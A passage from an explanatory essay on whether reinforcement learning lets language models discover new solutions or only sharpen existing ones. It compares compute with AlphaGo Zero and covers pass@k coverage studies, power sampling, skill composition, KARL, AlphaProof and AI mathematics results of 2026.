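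The closest parallel to AlphaGo Zero is QUEEN, a chess-playing language model from Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. They connected a general language model with 3 billion parameters to Leela, a strong chess network that they left unchanged, and trained the connection on questions about the board. After learning from 15,000 explanations written by GPT-5.6-Sol, the model repeated this loop seven times:

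1. It explains a position and names three promising moves. If all three are mistakes according to the chess engine Stockfish, Stockfish's best move replaces the worst of them.
2. It explains the position after each move. If one of these explanations recommends a mistake, the process starts again from that position.
3. Another language model combines the three explanations into a new one for the original position.
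4. Stockfish rejects the new explanation if its line of play is worse than the original's, and QUEEN trains on the rest.

QUEEN's rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697, close to the median grandmaster's 2,730 on the same online scale. By the Elo formula, the first version would win about one game in 195 against the last. Gemini-3.1-Pro was rated 2,201 and GPT-5.6-Sol 2,071, though each rating is based on only 32 games.

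This is a far larger gain than tree search has brought in training on mathematics. Like AlphaGo Zero, QUEEN learned to imitate a search. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it had help from Stockfish, which supplied moves and removed bad explanations, and from Leela, which already played at a near-superhuman level without search. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced Leela with a written description of the board, they rated the model 514 before the loop began, the same rating they gave a model that lost all 32 of its games.

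In positions with at least five good moves, QUEEN and Leela chose different moves 54% of the time, so QUEEN doesn't simply copy Leela. Even so, much of QUEEN's improvement may have come from learning to use chess knowledge already in Leela.

In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026), the language model learned from stronger players instead of playing against itself. Separate networks learned board games through self-play with search, and a program turned their searches into written reasoning that compares moves and their consequences. Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on this text raised its win rate on games it had not trained on from 15% to 45%, and its average on six mathematics tests from 24.1 to 36.6.

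## Did the game systems simply train for longer?

The game systems used far more computation than most published experiments on language models, but that explains only part of the difference. By one estimate, the language model DeepSeek-R1 used more computation for reinforcement learning than AlphaGo Zero did. Training a language model for longer in the usual way also tends to reduce its coverage.

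### A worked comparison

In its three-day run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games. At about 150 moves per game and 1,600 simulations per move, with one network evaluation per simulation, that makes

4.9 million × 150 × 1,600 ≈ 1.2 × 10^12 evaluations

The run in which Yue and colleagues tracked coverage had 450 steps, each with 128 problems and eight answers per problem, so the model wrote 460,800 answers. An answer could have up to 8,192 tokens, and each token takes one evaluation of the network, which makes at most

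460,800 × 8,192 ≈ 3.8 × 10^9 evaluations

AlphaGo Zero's total is about 310 times larger than the language model's. Its total assumes 150 moves per game, which is typical for Go, but the true average may differ because Silver and colleagues let the program resign lost games and cut games off only at 722 moves. The language model's total assumes that answers reached the length limit, but they were probably much shorter. The two correct base-model answers that Yue and colleagues print have about 1,000 tokens each, and at that length AlphaGo Zero's total would be about 2,500 times larger.

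An evaluation takes roughly the same amount of computation in both systems. AlphaGo Zero's network has 40 main layers, each applying 256 small filters to 256 input planes at all 361 points of the board. This comes to about 1.7 × 10^10 arithmetic operations per position. A language model with 7 billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10^10 operations to generate a token. Learning from the token takes more, so Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* uses a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, or 4.2 × 10^10 for this model. On these figures, AlphaGo Zero's run took about 2 × 10^22 operations and the language model's took at most 1.6 × 10^20, a ratio of about 125.

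The gap comes entirely from search. AlphaGo Zero chose about 735 million moves in three days, while the language model may have chosen up to 3.8 billion tokens, about five times as many. But AlphaGo Zero evaluated 1,600 positions before each move, while the language model ran its network once per token.

### What developers have disclosed

The table compares these runs with DeepSeek-R1, Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, three language models whose developers published enough detail for an estimate. The figures for these models come from Epoch AI and cover only the reinforcement-learning stage.

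| Run | Evaluations or tokens | Operations | Share of pretraining computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.5 billion | 4 × 10^19 | under 0.01% |
| Yue and colleagues, 450 steps | at most 3.8 billion | at most 1.6 × 10^20 | not estimated |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 1.2 trillion | 2 × 10^22 | no pretraining |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | not estimated | 1 × 10^23 | under 1% |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 7 trillion | 2.4 × 10^23 | no pretraining |
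| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 trillion | 6 × 10^23 | about 20% |

DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning used about 30 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, and more than twice as much as the 40-day run. These are rough estimates. The Phi-4-reasoning estimate, for example, assumes an average answer of 10,000 tokens.

AlphaStar's run was also within the range of language-model training. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, DeepMind trained each of the league's twelve agents on 32 third-generation TPUs for 44 days, or about 400,000 TPU-hours in total. Nvidia reported 140,000 H100-hours for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, and an H100 is several times faster than one of those TPUs.

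The leading laboratories have disclosed much less about how they now divide computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In 2025, OpenAI showed a chart in which its reasoning model o3 had used ten times as much training computation as its predecessor, o1. Epoch AI thinks the chart almost certainly refers to reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not say how much computation o1 used, how it counted, or how much its side experiments used. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that every company was still spending little on the reinforcement-learning stage, and that companies were racing to raise this to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Epoch AI estimates that hundreds of millions of dollars would buy more than 10^26 operations, over 150 times its estimate for DeepSeek-R1.

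Larger runs raise average scores, but they need far more computation to do so. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's benchmark results to estimate that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more training computation to match the gain from 100 times more computation at the time of answering. He argues that the recent increases in training were feasible only because they started from a very low base. His estimate concerns average performance, so it doesn't show whether the larger runs discovered anything.

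### Total computation, or how a system uses it

Total computation does not appear to be the main cause. In Hex, the networks that Anthony and colleagues trained on search became stronger than those they trained with a policy gradient using the same amount of computation. The Go program QZero went from random play to about AlphaGo's level in roughly 25,000 GPU-hours, less than a fifth of what Llama-Nemotron Ultra's reinforcement learning used.

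Run length does complicate one comparison within Go, between AlphaGo's policy-gradient stage and AlphaGo Zero. The policy-gradient stage lasted a day and used no search, so its 1.3 million games needed only about 190 million evaluations, some 6,000 times fewer than AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. Its gain of a few hundred Elo points doesn't show how strong the policy would have become after months of training.

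Computation per task matters as well as the total. AlphaGo Zero used all its computation on Go, where the rules stay the same, so what it learned in one game helped in the next. DeepSeek-R1's two trillion tokens covered many kinds of problems. A language model trained on one kind of problem can get much further with little computation. In the Manufactoria experiment, the model made about 400,000 attempts at a single family of puzzles, fewer than the 460,800 answers in the run by Yue and colleagues, and went from solving none of the test puzzles to solving nearly all of them. It also received partial credit during the warm-up, so concentrating on one family of puzzles was not its only advantage.

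At least in Go, the game systems did not replace their policy with an improved one much more often than the language models did. Silver and colleagues tested 700 new networks in three days and adopted only those that clearly beat the current one, so AlphaGo Zero's playing policy changed at most 700 times. Yue and colleagues updated their language model 450 times and sampled from the new version after each update.

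Training the language model for longer would not reproduce AlphaGo Zero's training, because the two systems learned from different data. Between two tests, AlphaGo Zero played about 7,000 games, which gave it about a million positions, each labelled with move probabilities from a search that played better than the network alone. The language model learned from 1,024 answers per update, all written at its own level of ability and each marked only right or wrong.

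### What happens to coverage as training continues

In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with PPO on Countdown, a task that requires combining three or four given numbers to reach a target. The model's range of solutions widened and then narrowed, and its pass@k followed the same pattern.

| Training step | pass@1 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
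| 0 | 0.1% | 7.6% | 22.8% |
| 25 | 0.5% | 21.8% | 41.6% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 50.0% | 59.6% |
| 75 | 12.9% | 48.2% | 54.3% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 44.1% | 45.7% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 37.6% | 38.5% |

Coverage more than doubled in the first 50 steps and then fell by about a third, although it stayed above the starting level. Much of the early rise probably came from learning the answer format, since fewer than 3% of the base model's answers were in a valid form. Coverage also fell later in training for a second model, trained with GRPO. Between steps 25 and 450, its pass@256 fell from 75.0% to 62.1%, while its pass@1 rose from 12.1% to 42.9%.

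*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model through 20 passes over about 7,500 mathematics problems, or 140 steps. On two harder test sets, Minerva and Olympiad, average pass@1 (the success rate on a single attempt) rose from about 26% to 37.3% in the first five passes, but only to 37.7% in the other fifteen. Average pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell from 79.7% to 75.2% in the first five passes and to 70.6% by the end.

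They explain this by where the updates go. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its success rate is probably around one in eight, and its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is then

1 − (7/8)^256 ≈ 1

More training on that problem can't widen coverage, but it can make the model's answers less varied. Over the run, the share of training effort that went to problems the model solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16% to 64%.

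To test the explanation, Chen and colleagues trained a version that updated only on problems where all eight attempts failed. GRPO learns nothing from such problems, but this method gives every wrong answer a reward of −1, which makes those answers less likely and leaves more probability for others. The trained model's pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult test sets. Ordinary training also produced models that solved some problems the base model had failed 256 times, but they lost more problems than they gained. Some of those gains and losses must be due to chance, because 256 attempts can easily miss a rare solution.

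### The case for much longer runs

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that coverage shrinks at first and widens again if training goes on long enough. Their argument starts from the expected change in a token's logit (its raw score). For a token v, it is proportional to

π(v) · [(1 − π(v)) · A(v) − Σ π(u) · A(u)]

where π is the token's probability, A its advantage, and the sum runs over all the other tokens u. Because of the factor π(v) at the front, a rare token hardly changes at first, while common tokens that earn reward grow quickly. Once a common token is nearly certain, 1 − π(v) is close to zero and its growth stops. If the model then happens to sample a rare token that earns more, that token has a positive advantage and the common one a negative advantage, so probability starts to move towards the rare one.

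This second stage depends on the rare token earning more than the common one, as it does in their example with three actions. With a pass-or-fail reward, two correct answers earn the same, so every token in a group of correct answers has an advantage of zero. Yao and colleagues reply that other parts of the update can make equal rewards count differently, but that effect is much weaker. Their experiments also compare finished runs without varying their length, so they don't test the proposed order of events. In the Countdown runs, coverage rose and then fell.

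Training for more steps and training on more answers per problem can have opposite effects. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) started from ProRL v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained for 3,000 steps with 16 answers per problem. More steps with 16 answers brought no further gain in mathematics and eventually lowered the score. With 512 answers per problem, the score started to rise again. One reason may be that an answer with a probability of 1% is missing from a group of 16 about 85% of the time, but from a group of 512 only 0.6% of the time. A correct answer missing from the group gets no reward and can lose probability when the update reinforces others. In the paper's simulation with 10,000 correct tokens, no correct token lost probability when the groups were very large.

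*BroRL* reports average scores, so it doesn't show that coverage grew. It started from ProRL v2, which by Yang's count rarely solves problems its base model can't, and that is a reason to doubt that long runs in general extend coverage. Yue and colleagues found more direct evidence linking computation to coverage, a small gain from generating 32 answers per problem. That run lasted only 220 steps but generated about 900,000 answers, twice as many as the 450-step run. But the model still had less coverage than its base, and its pass@1 had not yet levelled off, so part of the advantage may come from stopping early.

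Most of the runs that track coverage over time are much smaller than the largest ones. Chen and colleagues generated at most 3.5 billion tokens, while DeepSeek-R1's training generated more than 500 times as many. A model can also score near zero for hundreds of steps and then improve suddenly, as in Manufactoria, so a short run that finds nothing new is weak evidence that a long one would find nothing. The steady losses of coverage are harder to dismiss, because a longer run with the same reward, the same problems and small groups of answers would have to recover solutions that the model has almost stopped sampling.

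## Which gains cannot be explained by sharpening?

On hard problems, reinforcement learning does much better than methods that only concentrate a base model's own probabilities, so the reward must add something. It may not add much, because it can pick out correct answers that the base model already gives occasionally. Better evidence of discovery comes from experiments where models chain known skills to solve longer problems than they trained on.

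### Power sampling

If reinforcement learning only made a model commit to answers it already rates as likely, concentrating the base model's probabilities with no training and no reward should work just as well. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with power sampling, which draws whole answers y with probability

p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α

Here p(y) is the base model's probability for the whole answer y, the sum runs over all possible answers, and α is greater than 1. Karan and Du mostly used α = 4.

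Suppose a model can give three answers. Answer A has a probability of 40%. B and C have 30% each and begin with the same word.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 61% | 19% | 19% |
| Low temperature, same exponent | 16% | 42% | 42% |

Low temperature applies the exponent to one token at a time. B and C start with the same word, which has a probability of 60%, so low temperature favours that word even though A is the most likely complete answer. Power sampling applies the exponent to complete answers, so it favours A. Neither method uses information about which answer is right. If B is correct, power sampling cuts the chance of success from 30% to 19%.

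Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible texts, so Karan and Du approximate the result by rewriting. The program writes a draft, picks a random point, rewrites everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version. If the base model writes the new version at its ordinary temperature, the chance of keeping it is the smaller of 1 and

(p(new) / p(old))^(α − 1)

With α = 4, the program always keeps a rewrite that is more likely than the current version, and it keeps a rewrite that is half as likely one time in eight. Karan and Du generate rewrites at low temperature, so this formula needs a correction. They build the answer in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten rewrites per block, and generate about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

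Concentrating probabilities can't add information to a model, but *Self-Improvement in Language Models* explains why it could still help. A model can easily calculate the probability of a given answer, but finding its most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method is always efficient. Good answers may therefore be hard to reach by ordinary sampling. If a model's likelier answers also tend to be correct, searching for them will raise its accuracy.

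The paper treats the log of the base model's probability as a reward. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β gives

π₀(y) · exp(log π₀(y) / β) = π₀(y)^(1 + 1/β)

before normalization. This is the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β, so a penalty of 1/3 corresponds to α = 4. The paper also proves that training a model on its own likeliest answers works when the base model already gives good answers enough probability.

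### Gains without training

Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO models trained only on mathematics. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt.

| Test and model | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-7B | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
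| Science questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |

In the first row, power sampling recovers 87% of GRPO's gain, and low temperature alone recovers 67%. Power sampling beat GRPO on programming, which was not part of GRPO's training. On MATH500 it also beat GRPO at every k above 1 and matched the base model at large k. Sharpening of this kind therefore doesn't have to reduce coverage.

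*Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy with a sampler that is 7 to 40 times faster. The sampler extends many drafts in parallel, dropping unlikely ones and copying likely ones.

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that neither the rewriting method nor Power-SMC reaches the power distribution. With a large α, the rewriting method accepts almost any text that is more likely and then gets stuck. In one Power-SMC run with 64 drafts, all the final drafts came from only six beginnings.

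They then compared these samplers with a cruder search that extends 16 low-temperature drafts and, every 64 tokens, keeps only copies of the four most likely. They also trained models to match the power distribution directly. The table gives accuracy on MATH500.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
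| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Keeping the likeliest drafts | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Trained to match the power distribution | collapsed | 78.4 | 43.6 |

The crude search did almost as well as Power-SMC, so the gains seem to come from selecting likely text. Matching the power distribution more closely helped one model, did less for another than Power-SMC did, and made the base model write answers that were far too short.

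Sharpening favors short answers because each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1. A 50-token answer with a probability of 0.9 per token has a total probability of about 0.005. A 500-token answer with 0.95 per token has a total probability of about 10^−11, even though each token is more likely. Raising both totals to the fourth power makes the ratio between them far larger. The samplers avoid this problem because they never get close to their target.

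Power sampling did much worse on harder problems in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems, while power sampling gave no consistent gain. On MATH500, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of GRPO's gain across three pairs of models. Karan and Du found a larger share partly because their baseline used the base model's probabilities unchanged, while the baseline in this paper already used a temperature of 0.6.

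The same paper used its token replacements to separate the effect of committing to a choice from the effect of making a better one. Using the trained model's token at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models disagreed gave 18.4% accuracy, which recovered about 90% of GRPO's gain. Using the base model's most likely token at such positions, after the same opening word, gave 14.7%, and the opening word alone gave 13.2%. Most of the benefit at those positions therefore came from choices that the base model did not favour.

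### The same training with and without a reward

The comparisons so far are between a trained model and a sampler, which differ in more than the reward. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) removed these other differences by using the same reinforcement-learning algorithm for several objectives. One rewarded correct answers, another rewarded answers that were likely under the base model, and a third trained the model to match the power distribution. Mixed versions added a reward for correct answers to the power-distribution objective.

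They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on moderately hard mathematics and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on harder problems. The table gives the Qwen3 model's results, averaged over three contests of 30 problems each.

| Training or sampling method | One try | Sixteen tries |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 22.2% | 35.6% |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 19.6% | 34.8% |
| Reward for likely answers, end of training | 12.3% | 19.6% |
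| Reward for likely answers, stopped early | 25.8% | 47.8% |
| Matching the power distribution, α = 1.25 | 26.3% | 47.8% |
| Reward for correct answers | 29.9% | 50.4% |

Rewarding correct answers worked best and stayed stable. Rewarding likely answers helped at first and then ruined the model. The training reward kept rising, so the problem was the objective rather than the training. The cause was again answer length. When Mittal and colleagues fixed the length, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for likely answers scored 60.0% on MATH500 instead of 19.6%.

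On easier problems, sharpening came closer to matching the gain from training. The same 3-billion-parameter model scored 58.3% on MATH500 before training, 65.8% with power sampling and 66.9% after training on correct answers.

Mittal and colleagues conclude that sharpening alone can't account for the benefits of a task reward. Their results support this for accuracy on the first attempt, where mild sharpening produced about half of the gain from the task reward. The support is much weaker for solving a problem within sixteen tries. There the mildly sharpened model gained 12 points, compared with 15 from the reward for correct answers, even though its training didn't use information about whether answers were right. Some of that gain may come from shorter answers that finish in time. Talwar and colleagues also found that mild sharpening, with α = 1.5, raised pass@k at large k.

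### What a reward can select

Rewarding correct answers trains a model to prefer the correct ones among its own answers, even when its probabilities did not already favor them. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) isolated this effect with arithmetic on eleven scrambled symbols, where results wrap around like hours on a clock. In some problems, the model had to find the result of applying several operations to a starting value, which suits working forwards. In others, it had to find the starting value from the result, which suits undoing each operation from the end.

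Three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to solve problems of two to five steps, one using forward reasoning, one using backward reasoning, and one using a random mix of the two. All three scored about 80%. They then trained with GRPO on problems of six to nine steps.

| Strategies taught beforehand | Accuracy on 6–9 steps after GRPO |
|---|---|
| Forward only | about 60% |
| Backward only | about 50% |
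| Both, chosen at random | at least 95% |

The model that had learned both strategies by imitation then learned, through reinforcement learning, to choose the right one for each problem. Concentrating its probabilities without a reward would probably not have achieved this, because it had been choosing strategies at random. But the models that had learned one strategy by imitation never learned the other. Reinforcement learning selected from what the models had already learned, which is sharpening in the wider sense used here.

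Krishnamurthy and colleagues also found that the strategies themselves improved, with fewer mistakes over longer chains, but only when the reinforcement-learning problems were harder than the earlier ones. They describe this as refining known patterns, but refinement can improve a model a lot on problems with many steps.

### Combining skills in longer problems

Practice on easier problems can let a model find solutions with many steps by making each step more reliable, as in the example of the 20 unusual choices. Short chains of known skills are suitable practice because a model solves them often enough to earn rewards.

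Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of gain in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. In their experiment, each skill is knowing what a particular function does to a string of text. The model first learned the functions one by one, then went through reinforcement learning on problems that used one function or chained two. They tested it on chains of up to eight. Yuan and colleagues report that it learned to combine functions in ways it had not practised, including longer chains. The ability also carried over to a second task in which the model had learned only the separate skills. Training the model to imitate text containing the same material produced neither result.

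In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, the trained model's lead in pass@k shrank with more tries on easy problems but widened on hard ones. Sharpening alone would not predict a widening lead, though a lead can also widen for a while before closing.

Other studies disagree about whether practising skills separately is enough:

- *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on individual mathematical skills. They often scored above 69% on each skill but usually failed problems that needed two at once. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.
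- *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on single operations did not reliably help with sequences of them. Training on sequences improved the sequences and mostly kept or improved the single operations.
- *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. Models trained on these pairs did better on chains of three than models trained on the original problems.

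Practice at combining parts seems to matter more than practice at each part, though the bouncing-ball programs in the DELTA tasks are an exception. Joined problems also make a pass-or-fail reward more informative, since a model rarely gets the second answer right without getting the first one right.

The model needs to learn the component skills first, though. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned these skills by imitation, then practised combining them through reinforcement learning. It solved 36.9% of problems in the hardest-to-memorize test, compared with 10.5% when it was trained directly to imitate solutions to the combined problems.

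How well models learn to combine skills depends on the shape of the combination as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the number task Countdown. After reinforcement learning, models solved problems with more numbers than they had trained on and found types of expression they had not seen. They mastered balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and stayed weak on expressions that nest to the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)).

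These experiments use small models and artificial tasks, and they mostly report average accuracy. They show that models can go beyond their training problems, but few sample the starting model often enough to show that it could never have solved the test problems.

### KARL and the limit of sixteen tries

*KARL* makes a similar claim for realistic tasks. Databricks trained the open model GLM 4.5 Air to answer questions by searching large document collections. In one task, TREC-Biogen, the model writes a biomedical report and is scored on the share of required facts it includes. In each round of training, the current model wrote new questions and attempted each one eight times. Databricks then trained it on those attempts, with a penalty for KL divergence from the version that had produced them.

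The average score rose from 66.0 to 85.0 over three rounds. KARL's result that the trained model's best of two attempts beat the base model's best of sixteen comes from this task. One attempt by the trained model matched the base model's best of eight, and the trained model always scored higher when both had the same number of attempts, up to sixteen.

Sixteen tries can't rule out sharpening. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* followed its 4-billion-parameter models much further on the AIME.

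| Tries per problem | Base model | After GRPO | Base with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The GRPO model led by 8 points at 16 attempts and by at least as much at 64, but the lead had disappeared by 256. A test that stopped at 16 would not have shown the lead disappearing. KARL's lead is larger, since its trained model needed about an eighth as many attempts as the base model, while the GRPO model needed about a quarter. But no one has checked whether KARL's lead would last with more attempts.

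The last column shows that the GRPO model's own coverage may understate what it learned, because the base model with borrowed tokens solved more problems in 256 tries than the GRPO model did. The lead of the base model with borrowed tokens over the base model alone could still be due to chance.

Databricks also tracked questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a task in which the model has to identify something that fits several clues. Of the questions the base model failed in all sixteen tries, the trained model solved 37% at least once. None of the questions the base model had always solved became unsolvable. Training used neither group, so the gains came from practice on other questions.

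But this comparison lacks a control. If the base model had a 2.9% chance of solving each "unsolved" question, it would solve 37% of them with another sixteen tries at each. In the Manufactoria experiment, by contrast, the starting model had failed 12,800 attempts.

The report-writing test contains only 65 questions. Databricks used some of them as examples when generating training questions, though it removed near-copies, so some of the rise to 85.0 may come from practice on similar questions.

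### Why agent tasks may be different

Agents may have more room to improve than models that answer a mathematics problem in one attempt. An agent can see that something has gone wrong when a search finds nothing or a program fails its tests, whereas a model doing mathematics usually has to find its own mistakes. Chaining attempts helps only when the checks are accurate, and tools can provide those checks.

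Agent tasks also take more steps, so making each step more reliable has a larger effect. If a task needs 200 correct steps, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of completing the task from about one in 1.4 billion to 13%. Real agents can recover from many mistakes, so the true effect is smaller.

The starting model has probably also seen few examples of an agent managing a long search. On BrowseComp-Plus, KARL's agent can take up to 200 steps and has to summarize its history whenever it gets too long. The base model often used all 200 steps without reaching an answer. After one round of training, the median length of an attempt fell from 50 steps to 20.

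Databricks tested how much of the gain came from better summaries by letting one model search and another summarize.

| Model that searches | Base model summarizes | Trained model summarizes |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Trained model | 0.46 | 0.57 |

Better summaries account for most of the improvement, and they help even when the base model does the searching. The base model might occasionally write equally good summaries, but it would have to do so several times in one attempt.

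Having many turns doesn't guarantee wider coverage. On the simulated shop tested by Oh and colleagues, the released model solved fewer tasks in 128 tries than its base model. Gains also depend on the training tasks. The version of KARL trained only on biomedical reports improved from 45.9 to 50.8 at listing everything that fits a description, but fell from 72.7 to 68.3 on questions about financial reports.

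## What do AI discoveries in mathematics show?

AI systems proved hundreds of open mathematical results in 2026, so language models can clearly go beyond the answers in their training text. We can't easily tell how much of this ability comes from reinforcement learning, because these systems probably had far more pretraining than the models in most pass@k tests and often worked on a problem for hours. The best-documented system is Google DeepMind's earlier AlphaProof, which gives a pretrained language model most of the conditions of a board game.

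### AlphaProof: theorem proving as a game

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which treats proving a theorem as a game. It works in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. A position is the list of statements still to prove, along with the available assumptions. A move is a tactic, a short command such as "start an induction on n". Lean applies the tactic and returns either the new position or an error. AlphaProof wins when no statements are left to prove.

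As in AlphaGo, the starting network learned by imitation. It had about three billion parameters and was pretrained on some 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then trained to predict about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. Given a position in a proof, the network suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs.

AlphaProof searches over these steps with a tree search like AlphaZero's. A tactic can be almost any short text, so the program has no list of legal moves. It samples tactics from the network, and samples more at positions it visits often. Some tactics split a goal into several parts that all need a proof, and the search rates such a tactic by its hardest part. Each step counts as −1, so if one part seems to need 3 more steps and the other 7, the tactic's value is −1 + min(−3, −7) = −8.

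DeepSeek's tree search on ordinary text failed partly because DeepSeek could not train a model to evaluate unfinished answers reliably. Lean can't evaluate how promising an unfinished proof is either, but it rejects invalid steps immediately and recognizes a finished proof without error, so the network can learn its estimates from exact results.

Self-play in Go generates its own training positions, but training on mathematics requires a stock of problems. Hubert and colleagues used a model based on Google's Gemini to translate about one million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. The model succeeded about 60% of the time on its first attempt, but a wrong translation is still useful because it is usually a precise statement. AlphaProof tries to both prove and disprove each statement and trains on what it finds. This main stage of training took about 80,000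 TPU-days, nearly five times as much TPU time as AlphaStar's league, though on different chips.

Google DeepMind (2024) tested AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the six problems into Lean. It solved three, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate program solved the geometry problem, and neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

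### More search or more training

For its hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps learning after the main training ends. A language model writes a very large number of variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalizations. AlphaProof trains on these as usual and returns to the original as it improves. The variants serve as a curriculum, so AlphaProof can learn even when every attempt at the original fails.

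Hubert and colleagues also compared this method with plain search on past olympiad problems. With search alone, AlphaProof solved about 33% of them using two minutes of TPU time per problem and about 44% using 12 hours. Training on variants raised this to about 54% with 50 TPU-days per problem and about 58% with 500.

Those figures don't cleanly separate the effect of search from the effect of training. Extending the search from two minutes to 12 hours, a 360-fold increase, added about 11 points, or roughly 4 for each tenfold increase. Training on variants for 50 days used another hundred times as much computation and added about 10 points, where the earlier trend would predict 8. Plain search might therefore have come close with the same amount of computation. But search usually brings smaller gains as it grows, as it did in the chess engine, so the advantage of training on variants is probably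 larger than two points.

Olympiad problems have known solutions, but a later agent solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes the agent, which was built by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, several of whom worked on AlphaProof. Language models propose proof strategies, and Lean checks each step.

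### The results of 2026

The most famous results of 2026 came from large language models that were not built around a tree search in Lean. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for a fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

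Three of the autumn results were among the best-known open problems in their fields:

- **The Unique Games Conjecture.** OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* accompanied the release of hundreds of results on October 6, including a proof of this conjecture. As Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, explains, it implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard.
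- **The Exponential Time Hypothesis.** This said that the logic puzzle 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced on October 26 that it is false.
- **The Riemann hypothesis.** This concerns the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on November 20 that he and Claude had proved it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof has 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof checkers.

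The refutation is an algorithm that counts the solutions of such puzzles in time that grows more slowly than exponentially, but it has no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The refutation matters because many proofs that other problems are hard assume the hypothesis.

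Two partial results came before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In August, an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but, according to Anthropic, raised the proven minimum share of zeros that satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. By October, AI had also proved the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis, that all the zeros lie at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could be. Human experts have since worked through that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

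### New to mathematics or new to the model

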